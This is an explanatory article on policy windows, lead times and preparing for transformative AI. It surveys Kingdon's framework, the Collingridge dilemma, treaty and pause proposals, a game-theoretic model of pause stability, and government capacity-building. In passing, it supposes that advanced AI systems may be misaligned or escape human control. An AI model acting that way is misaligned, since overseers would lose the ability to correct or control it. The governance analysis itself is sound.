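# Policy windows and preparation time before transformative AI

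## What policy windows, lead times and AI timelines are

Artificial intelligence now changes from month to month, while major legislation takes years. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model in the 25 days between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each model briefly led the capability rankings until the next came out (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). The scientists who write a yearly international assessment of AI safety had to issue two extra updates that autumn because a yearly schedule had become too slow. By contrast, deregulating American airlines took years, even though presidents of both parties supported it. The Senate hearings that launched the reform were held in 1975, the statute followed in October 1978, and the old regulator was due to close in January 1985 (Bailey, *Air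 Transportation Deregulation*).

AI may transform economies and security within a few years, or only after decades. Measures to prepare for this, such as statutes, trained inspectors, treaties and technical safeguards, take time to become effective. A government that starts late may have no protection when it needs it, but one that starts early spends money and political effort on a technology it does not yet understand, and may pass laws based on mistaken ideas about it.

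### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

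- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of this size.
- They could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main cause of the change.

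Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" means. Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that the term reminds people of the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history and found that the change following the original industrial revolution was far larger than anything that came with the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions". By that standard, the spread of the computer would not count as transformative.

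Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by what a system can do, whatever its effect on the world. Definitions vary, but Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters.

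Karnofsky thought that either of these would probably be transformative, but that AI could also be transformative without being either. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, and still lack many ordinary human abilities. So if a government waits for AGI before acting, AI could become transformative before it acts.

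Definitions of transformative AI also differ on speed. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab white paper (2024) describes it as a transition on the scale of the earlier revolutions but much faster, while Karnofsky's definition sets no time limit. The difference matters a good deal for preparation, since legislatures could probably keep up with a change that took a century.

### Capability, use and social change

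Forecasters call an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level a timeline. A good one gives a range of probabilities instead of a single year. It also has to specify which event it refers to, and many public arguments about timelines go wrong at exactly this point. Sarma and colleagues separate three events:

- **The capability exists.** Some system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
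- **The capability is in wide use.** Products and workplaces have taken it up, but the broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Society changes.** The effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

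Nobody knows how far apart the three dates will be. Productivity rose across whole sectors two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster: ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption, which would bring the dates even closer together. They still distinguish between the dates, rightly, because different policies depend on different dates. A system that can help to build a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if only a few people can use it. Changes to schooling or unemployment insurance can follow changes in the labour market, which leaves more time to watch and adjust.

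The first date is also the hardest for a government to identify, because the event happens inside a private company and laboratory tests may not settle whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that cause the most concern.

### Lead time and the latest start date

Lead time is the time from the decision to start a measure until the measure works in practice. Passing a law is only part of it. An agency with a statute and no staff does not yet protect anybody. Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date gives the latest start date:

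latest start date = arrival date − lead time

Suppose a government wants inspectors for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the work of building them. In this example, with invented figures, passing the statute takes two years, setting up and staffing the office takes one, and training the inspectors and trying out their methods takes another, so the lead time is four years. If the systems that worry the government arrive at the start of 2032, it must begin by the start of 2028. If they arrive at the start of 2030, it needed to begin by the start of 2026, and a government that begins in December 2026 will have its inspectors almost a year too late.

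Which of the three arrival dates to use in this sum depends on the measure. For the inspectors, it is the date when the dangerous capability first exists. For a programme to retrain displaced workers, it is the date when displacement begins. If those dates are ten years apart and the two measures have the same lead time, their latest start dates are also ten years apart.

The arrival date is uncertain, so the latest start date is too, and deciding what to start first requires reasoning with probabilities. People's assumptions about the arrival date already shape what they recommend. RAND took part in wargames on advanced AI in 2024, and Sarma and colleagues report that the players' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

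Researchers can study a problem, lawyers can draft a bill and agencies can train staff in most years, given some money. But a government cannot schedule a legislative vote at will, so part of the lead time depends on politics.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The standard account of when such votes become possible comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington in the 1970s and published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the resulting "multiple streams framework" as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, in which people can see the same problem in more than one way. The framework divides the activity around government into three streams that run largely independently.

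In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government ought to solve. A change in a statistic, an accident or complaints about an existing programme can prompt this, but many bad conditions are never seen as problems for government.

In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies and interest groups develop, criticise and combine proposals. This can go on for years without any politician paying attention. According to the summary of the framework in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the proposals that last tend to be thought through in detail and feasible to carry out.

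The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and pressure from organised interests. It also includes smaller events; Brookings gives the example of a newly appointed judge.

A policy window is a limited period in which the problem, policy and politics streams can join, allowing a normally blocked change to pass. A change in the problem or politics stream usually opens it. Examples in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* include a new problem or a new way of defining one, a new government or parliament, and a shift in the national mood. Some openings, such as elections, are predictable. A crisis can also open a window.

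Someone has to join the streams. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and attach it to whatever problem has the politicians' attention. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) summarizes their work as framing the problem, having a solution ready and using the moment when policymakers have a motive to adopt it. One analyst whom Kingdon interviewed, quoted in *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022), compared them to surfers, who will miss the big wave if they are not ready to paddle when it comes.

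Policy windows close for several reasons. The legislature may pass a law, even an inadequate one, and everyone then feels the matter is settled. It may fail to pass one and be unwilling to try again. The event that caused the concern may fade from attention, or a sympathetic minister may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal to offer. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress this last danger, noting that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows for major change close unused.

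Airline deregulation was one of Kingdon's cases. Since 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Work in the policy stream began early. In 1962 the economist Richard Caves found no evidence that the industry needed federal control over entry, and later studies showed that airlines flying only within California, which the board did not regulate, charged about half as much. This research did not change federal policy for years.

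The other streams developed later. A decade of inflation and unemployment had made prices a political issue, and wage and price controls had failed. In 1975 Stephen Breyer, on leave from Harvard Law School, organised Senate hearings for Edward Kennedy that presented the economists' findings as a problem anyone could understand. Flying 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles on an unregulated carrier cost $18.75, while flying 399 miles from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. The big airlines and their unions opposed the reform. Alfred Kahn, an economist who took over the board in 1977, loosened its rules so that Congress could see cheap fares before it voted. Congress also passed the less controversial cargo reform separately in November 1977, eleven months before the passenger law.

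These details come from Bailey, who sat on the board under Kahn, so this is an account from the winning side. Still, sixteen years passed between Caves's study and the passenger law, and the policy window was open for only the last three. If the economists had started their research in 1975, there would have been much less evidence to present at the hearings.

Cairney argues that the flexible metaphors in Kingdon's framework let most scholars apply it superficially. Metaphors that fit nearly every past reform are also little help in predicting the next one, so the framework cannot show whether a window for AI legislation will open in 2027 or 2032. It does suggest what to do in the meantime, since work in the policy stream can continue while the window is shut.

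### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

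*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that the gap is a fault. It argues that a well-designed, long-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to a new technology, and that early rules may lock in early designs and discourage experiments. General law on negligence or fraud does apply to a new machine from its first day. It is harder to believe that such law would be enough for a change the size of the industrial revolution, which eventually led to factory acts and much other new law.

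A faster legislature would not solve everything, however. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can steer it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms, workers and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated. But the two problems differ, because a parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem and would still not know, in the early years, which law to pass.

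Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. These include keeping several technical options open so that society does not rely on just one, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched. All of them aim to make a wrong decision easy to reverse.

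Experience since 1980 partly supports this optimism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up, and that civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records. Control worked where people already understood how the harm came about, as with exhaust fumes, or where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment. It has gone worse where the harm was of a new kind or depended on how people responded, or where the technology was diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI has most of the features of these harder cases, although only a few companies build the most capable systems, which might help. The article adds that catching up late, as countries did with pollution, works only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

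The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same bind for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People hold four competing views on how governments should respond. Some want to restrict frontier AI now, while that is still possible. Others would build up the government's own expertise and staff before regulating. A third group would regulate in response to evidence of harm and, in the meantime, make society more resilient to shocks. A fourth group expects no serious reform until a crisis forces it, and would use the time before then to prepare proposals. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much time is left; how long laws, agencies, treaties and safeguards take to work; whether legislatures ever act on this scale without a disaster;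 and how much worse laws are when they are written in a hurry.

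## The case for restricting frontier AI now

People who want to restrict frontier AI now think governments may soon lose the chance to do so. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the probability that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) does not claim that this number is precise. It reflects basic disputes about AI that Irving expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course, so Irving wants to pause development now.

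The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI may arrive before governments are ready for it.
2. There may be no reliable warning.
3. Some errors are permanent, above all losing control of systems more capable than people.
4. Restrictions become harder to enforce the longer governments wait.
5. So governments should first buy time, and use it to solve the other problems.

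The first premise does not need a confident forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for a halt on the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

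Advocates of restricting frontier AI now point out that dangerous systems may arrive with little warning, because the field can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous and progress sometimes jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

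The fourth premise makes this an argument for acting now. The computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year, so dangerous training runs would gradually fit into smaller facilities that inspectors would struggle to find. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to control who runs it. This is a good reason not to delay restriction, but it concerns only enforcement, and waiting might still make a restriction easier to pass.

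### Four proposals

People who accept the argument want different policies. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence outright, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges them not to wait for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in November 2025.

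The other two proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal named Plan A. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes ways to slow American companies before any treaty exists.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who enforces it | When it ends |
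|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's prohibition | Development of superintelligence | National governments, backed by a treaty | No end date or exit test |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades |
| Plan A | Fast automated AI research, and secrecy about research | The United States and China, auditing each other | Superintelligence in 2040 |
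| US pacing | American companies' work on more capable models | The US government, through auditors inside the companies | No fixed date; about a year at most if China keeps racing |

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no technical method for controlling superintelligence is in sight, but that governments could police a ban because so few companies supply the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The data centres are also visible from satellites. Under the proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty, whose members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

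Miotti compares this with nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired the bomb after the non-proliferation treaty came into force, and on Miotti's own account even one superintelligence would be too many. Inspectors also cannot test for superintelligence before somebody has built it.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets limits on things inspectors can count. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps in a computer) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies could not train a new model of that size, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about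 $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

A limit on computation would not be effective for long by itself. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run about 80 times larger does today. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such research.

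An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. One weakness is that a surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites, although each would also run its own verification effort. Penalties range from sanctions to pre-emptive action against a project that might produce superintelligence. Because the political will for such a treaty does not exist, the proposal is to reach it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

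Plan A lets AI keep improving, but slowly. The two governments make their deal in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. According to the summary of a Kokotajlo interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the main rule is a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Companies would have to publish their frontier research, and dozens of them in several countries would catch up with the leaders, so that no small group would control the first superintelligence.

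Auditors from each country would work in the other's data centres and in the chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a side that broke the deal could expect to lose its computing power. The authors recommend these measures but do not predict that they will be adopted.

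*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also discusses a complete stop, called Plan S, but rejects it mainly because treaties do not last. The START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years, and if a ban on AI collapsed in the same way, the race would restart in worse conditions. The summary is still sympathetic to Plan S and describes it as the better choice for anyone who expects the deal to be stable and sees little use in having more capable AI early on.

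The proposals for the United States alone are more modest and quicker to apply. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose the simplest of them today, with little setup:

- Companies stop improving their models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies spend at least 70% of it on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
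- Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk each company is creating, and the government sets a ceiling, for instance a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

The group prefers the risk ceiling in principle but admits that companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates. It is confident that strict limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to start them today, but all support an immediate trial of milder limits.

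### How a restriction might end

A government will hesitate to sign a treaty if it cannot see how the treaty's limits could later be loosened or lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the conditions for doing so in a treaty that caps training computation. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap by a step, while meeting a "termination condition" ends the treaty. Finke gives four criteria for choosing these conditions, in order of priority: they should track the real danger, leave states some freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

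No condition for ending a treaty that restricts AI does well on every criterion. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is only slightly better evidence of safety, because restricted systems may behave well when unrestricted ones would not. Someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could also stage an accident. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but experts have not agreed how much would be enough. Governments could appoint a council to judge, but it might weigh unemployment against extinction differently than they would.

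Earlier treaties offer little help in deciding what should end a restriction. Finke looked at eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

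The most important choice may be what happens when the parties disagree. Finke's version requires agreement to extend the restrictions, so the government most eager to resume development could end them by refusing. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council changes policy only by consensus, so the more cautious of the two powers could keep the restrictions in place. The second rule better protects against lifting them too early, but a government that expects to regret accepting that rule may never sign.

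### How long a pause could hold

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has found a reason a pause could become unstable even if both sides keep their word. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. One is six months ahead, and each worries that the other will resume in secret.

Gan starts with how fast a cheat could catch up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has discovered. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as the gap closes. The follower would therefore need 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that had stopped.

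Suppose the follower respects the pause for a year and then cheats. The gap is the same as before, but the follower has many more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme would then catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it began after two years of the pause. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart before the follower catches up.

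The next step is to ask how good the monitoring must be. In the units of the model, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. If the other side discovers a cheat in time, the race resumes. Writing p for the chance of timely discovery, cheating stops paying when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

which gives p = 0.32. Inspectors thus need only about a one-in-three chance of discovering the cheat in time, but keeping it there becomes more expensive. When the response time halves, monitoring has to be twice as intensive and costs twice as much. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, since that is all it gains by avoiding a race. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring reaches this limit when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

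Better terms can postpone that date. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it, the agreement becomes safer. Gan cuts its assumed chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring worth more, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to month 31.8. By then, less of the planned 36-month pause remains than a cheat would need to catch up. Other changes bring the date forward:

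| Change to the baseline | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time to answer cheating by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
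| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan does not offer these dates as forecasts, and they depend on strong assumptions. The values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The baseline assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that a temporary lead during the pause is decisive. If all that mattered were reaching the final level of AI first, cheating by the follower would not be decisive, because in the model the leader restarts on schedule and still gets there first.

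Whether the agreement can hold also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the game, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario produces a figure of 80%. At that level, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race, even after discovering a cheat. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

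The model's mechanism is more believable than its dates. Only the growth of computing power shortens the response time in the model, so the response time would shrink more slowly under a treaty that also limited the number of chips. That matters for Plan A, whose pause lasts 60 months, far longer than anything in the table. Scher and colleagues considered going further by scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it, partly to preserve the use of today's AI.

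### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that rivals may not join. Scher and colleagues largely concede this. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they want global enforcement. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

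Gan's results suggest that the choice of restriction matters a lot. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80%. If the leader alone spends 70% of its computing power on customers, 25% on safety and 5% on capability, the chance falls to 41%. A ceiling on monthly risk, the kind of rule the AI Futures Project prefers, raises the chance to 97% because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up. The group says it would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, which might avoid the problem. These figures also depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either finishes.

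Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. IFP, an American think tank, finds the word "pacing" vague and warns that nobody should slow AI lightly, given those benefits, though it supports some preparation. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that a slowdown would take away the best available answer to falling fertility and productivity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about Plan A, describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. That rate is the planners' own prediction, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts their view of AI. It also doesn't help defend the draft treaty, whose drafters admit that they would give up valuable AI, possibly for decades. Their case depends on the risk being large, and someone who puts it at one in ten thousand has little reason to accept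 that loss.

A pause might also achieve nothing. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and solve the problems superintelligence brings, but people have to use the time well. The main problem is alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If progress on alignment requires experiments on more capable systems, a halt at today's level postpones the useful work. The AI Futures Project shares this worry and would prefer to have most of the extra time come later, when AI can help with the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may themselves be misaligned, so relying on them would be risky.

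Gan's model cannot settle this, because Gan chose its rate of learning to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much good a slowdown would do. At that rate, a year of safety research in the model cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. Unused computing power also piles up during an international pause, so if the agreement collapses, AI could advance faster than if nobody had paused.

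Restrictions also face political obstacles. Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt their treaty soon, and Miotti sees minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation. Still, more than 150 British and Canadian legislators have backed binding limits, and bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls for Britain to take the lead. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement whose signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, which is a weaker request than a pause today.

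Even a government convinced of the danger might choose to take over the AI companies instead. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked why such a government would leave AI in private hands at all. Others may dislike the powers officials would need to enforce a ban, such as tracking chips and questioning researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for liberty because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse with narrow legal powers and shared international control.

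Their other response to the lack of support is to have a draft ready for when leaders want one, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do before a policy window opens. The AI Futures Project would begin with trials, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their computing power on published safety research. Even these trials would require people who can measure a model's capabilities and check how a company uses its chips, and the group wants the government to start developing that expertise now.

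## The case for building government capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock (2026), two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, agree with the AI Futures Project that governments should develop expertise in AI now, but would leave heavy regulation of AI companies for later. *Radical Optionality*, their paper, argues that governments should spend lavishly on becoming able to regulate AI well. "Optionality" means the range of responses that a government can still carry out competently when it learns more.

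Their case rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- The institutions that provide oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

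Winter and Bullock leave the ten-year possibility for other writers to discuss. They defend the need for oversight by analogy with nuclear technology, arguing that governments may have overregulated nuclear power stations, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

Building government capacity is urgent because it takes a long time. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and exchange information, and design legal powers that are flexible but still lawful. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, Winter and Bullock expect it to be too late for a proportionate response. A government that then regulates in a panic may harm the industry without protecting the public. Winter and Bullock oppose writing detailed rules today because governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to change later. Their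 example is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

They would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. The reasoning is a simple expected-value calculation. If a measure costs C and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit B, it is worth buying when

0.05 × B > C, or B > 20 × C

A programme costing $1 billion therefore has to be worth at least $20 billion if it works. That is less than a thousandth of annual American economic output. Winter and Bullock go further, saying the benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, which implies a benefit 20,000 times the cost if the programme works. Even that may not be absurd for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

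The calculation is less convincing for resources other than money. Winter and Bullock would also use almost unlimited political capital, but a senator who uses up favours on a measure that fails has fewer left for one that might work. Likewise, if the few AI experts willing to take a government job work on a measure that fails, they have less time for others. The calculation also assumes that a measure has no effect in the 95% of cases where it doesn't succeed, but a bad measure could do harm. Winter and Bullock partly allow for this by ruling out anything that would noticeably slow innovation.

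### What the measures would make possible

| Measure | What a government would do now | What it could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Have companies send an agency their safety test results and security measures in confidence | Write rules using officials who already know how to read and protect such data |
| Transparency duties | Have companies publish their safety policies | Use outside researchers' criticism, and audit companies against their own promises |
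| Whistleblower protection | Forbid companies to punish employees who report serious dangers | Learn of a danger that a company has kept quiet |
| Information sharing | Open secure channels between agencies and with allies | Coordinate a response in an emergency without having to build the channels first |
| Updatable definitions | Let an agency decide which models a law covers | Change the coverage without passing a new law |
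| Model testing | Fund a public testing centre and encourage independent testers | Judge a new model without relying on its developer |
| Security standards | Set voluntary standards for protecting models, and make them a condition of grants and contracts | Control a dangerous model before a foreign government has stolen a copy |

Whistleblowers need a new law to protect them because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rules. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI companies, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect reports of "substantial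 and specific" dangers to the public nationwide, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

Legal definitions based on the computing power or money spent on training go out of date for the same reason as the draft treaty's limit on computation. A cost threshold in an earlier California bill would have been out of date within months. SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, has only a weak remedy. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a state agency must recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more freedom to decide which models count, but it attaches duties to models rather than companies, so it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new one with duties of its own.

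For testing, the first American step would be to establish the government's testing centre in law, with more money and a wider mandate. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its director resigned in July after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre, since renamed, was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

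Winter and Bullock think hiring matters more than anything else on their list. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also oppose any congressional ban on state AI laws before there is a federal law to replace them. Since Congress passes few laws, they expected such a ban to leave the country with neither state nor federal rules for years. Congress considered a ten-year ban in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

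### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be very capable, governments might do better to wait and let it help them prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this idea seriously in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that can do research might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Some people conclude that alignment is the only problem worth working on today, since an aligned superintelligence could solve the others and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant.

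MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Their test is, in effect, whether AI will be able to help before the problem arises and the best opportunities to solve it will still be open by then.

Searching for new drugs by hand passes the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory finds one promising compound a year, and that in five years AI will find a hundred a year. Doubling the laboratory's budget now might produce five extra compounds before the AI arrives. The AI would match those five in less than three weeks. The extra money would help patients in the meantime, but it would hardly affect what happens afterwards.

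Safeguards against people using AI to seize power have to exist before the AI that could help design better ones. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, so they fail on the second question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a deal in which the United States and China promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them builds superintelligence first. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with everything. Its expected share is 0.2 × 100% = 20%, the same as a guaranteed fifth. Most governments would much prefer the guarantee, because a fifth of an enormously richer world is plenty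 and the gamble usually leaves them with nothing. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. (Making the promise binding is a separate difficulty, which the paper acknowledges.)

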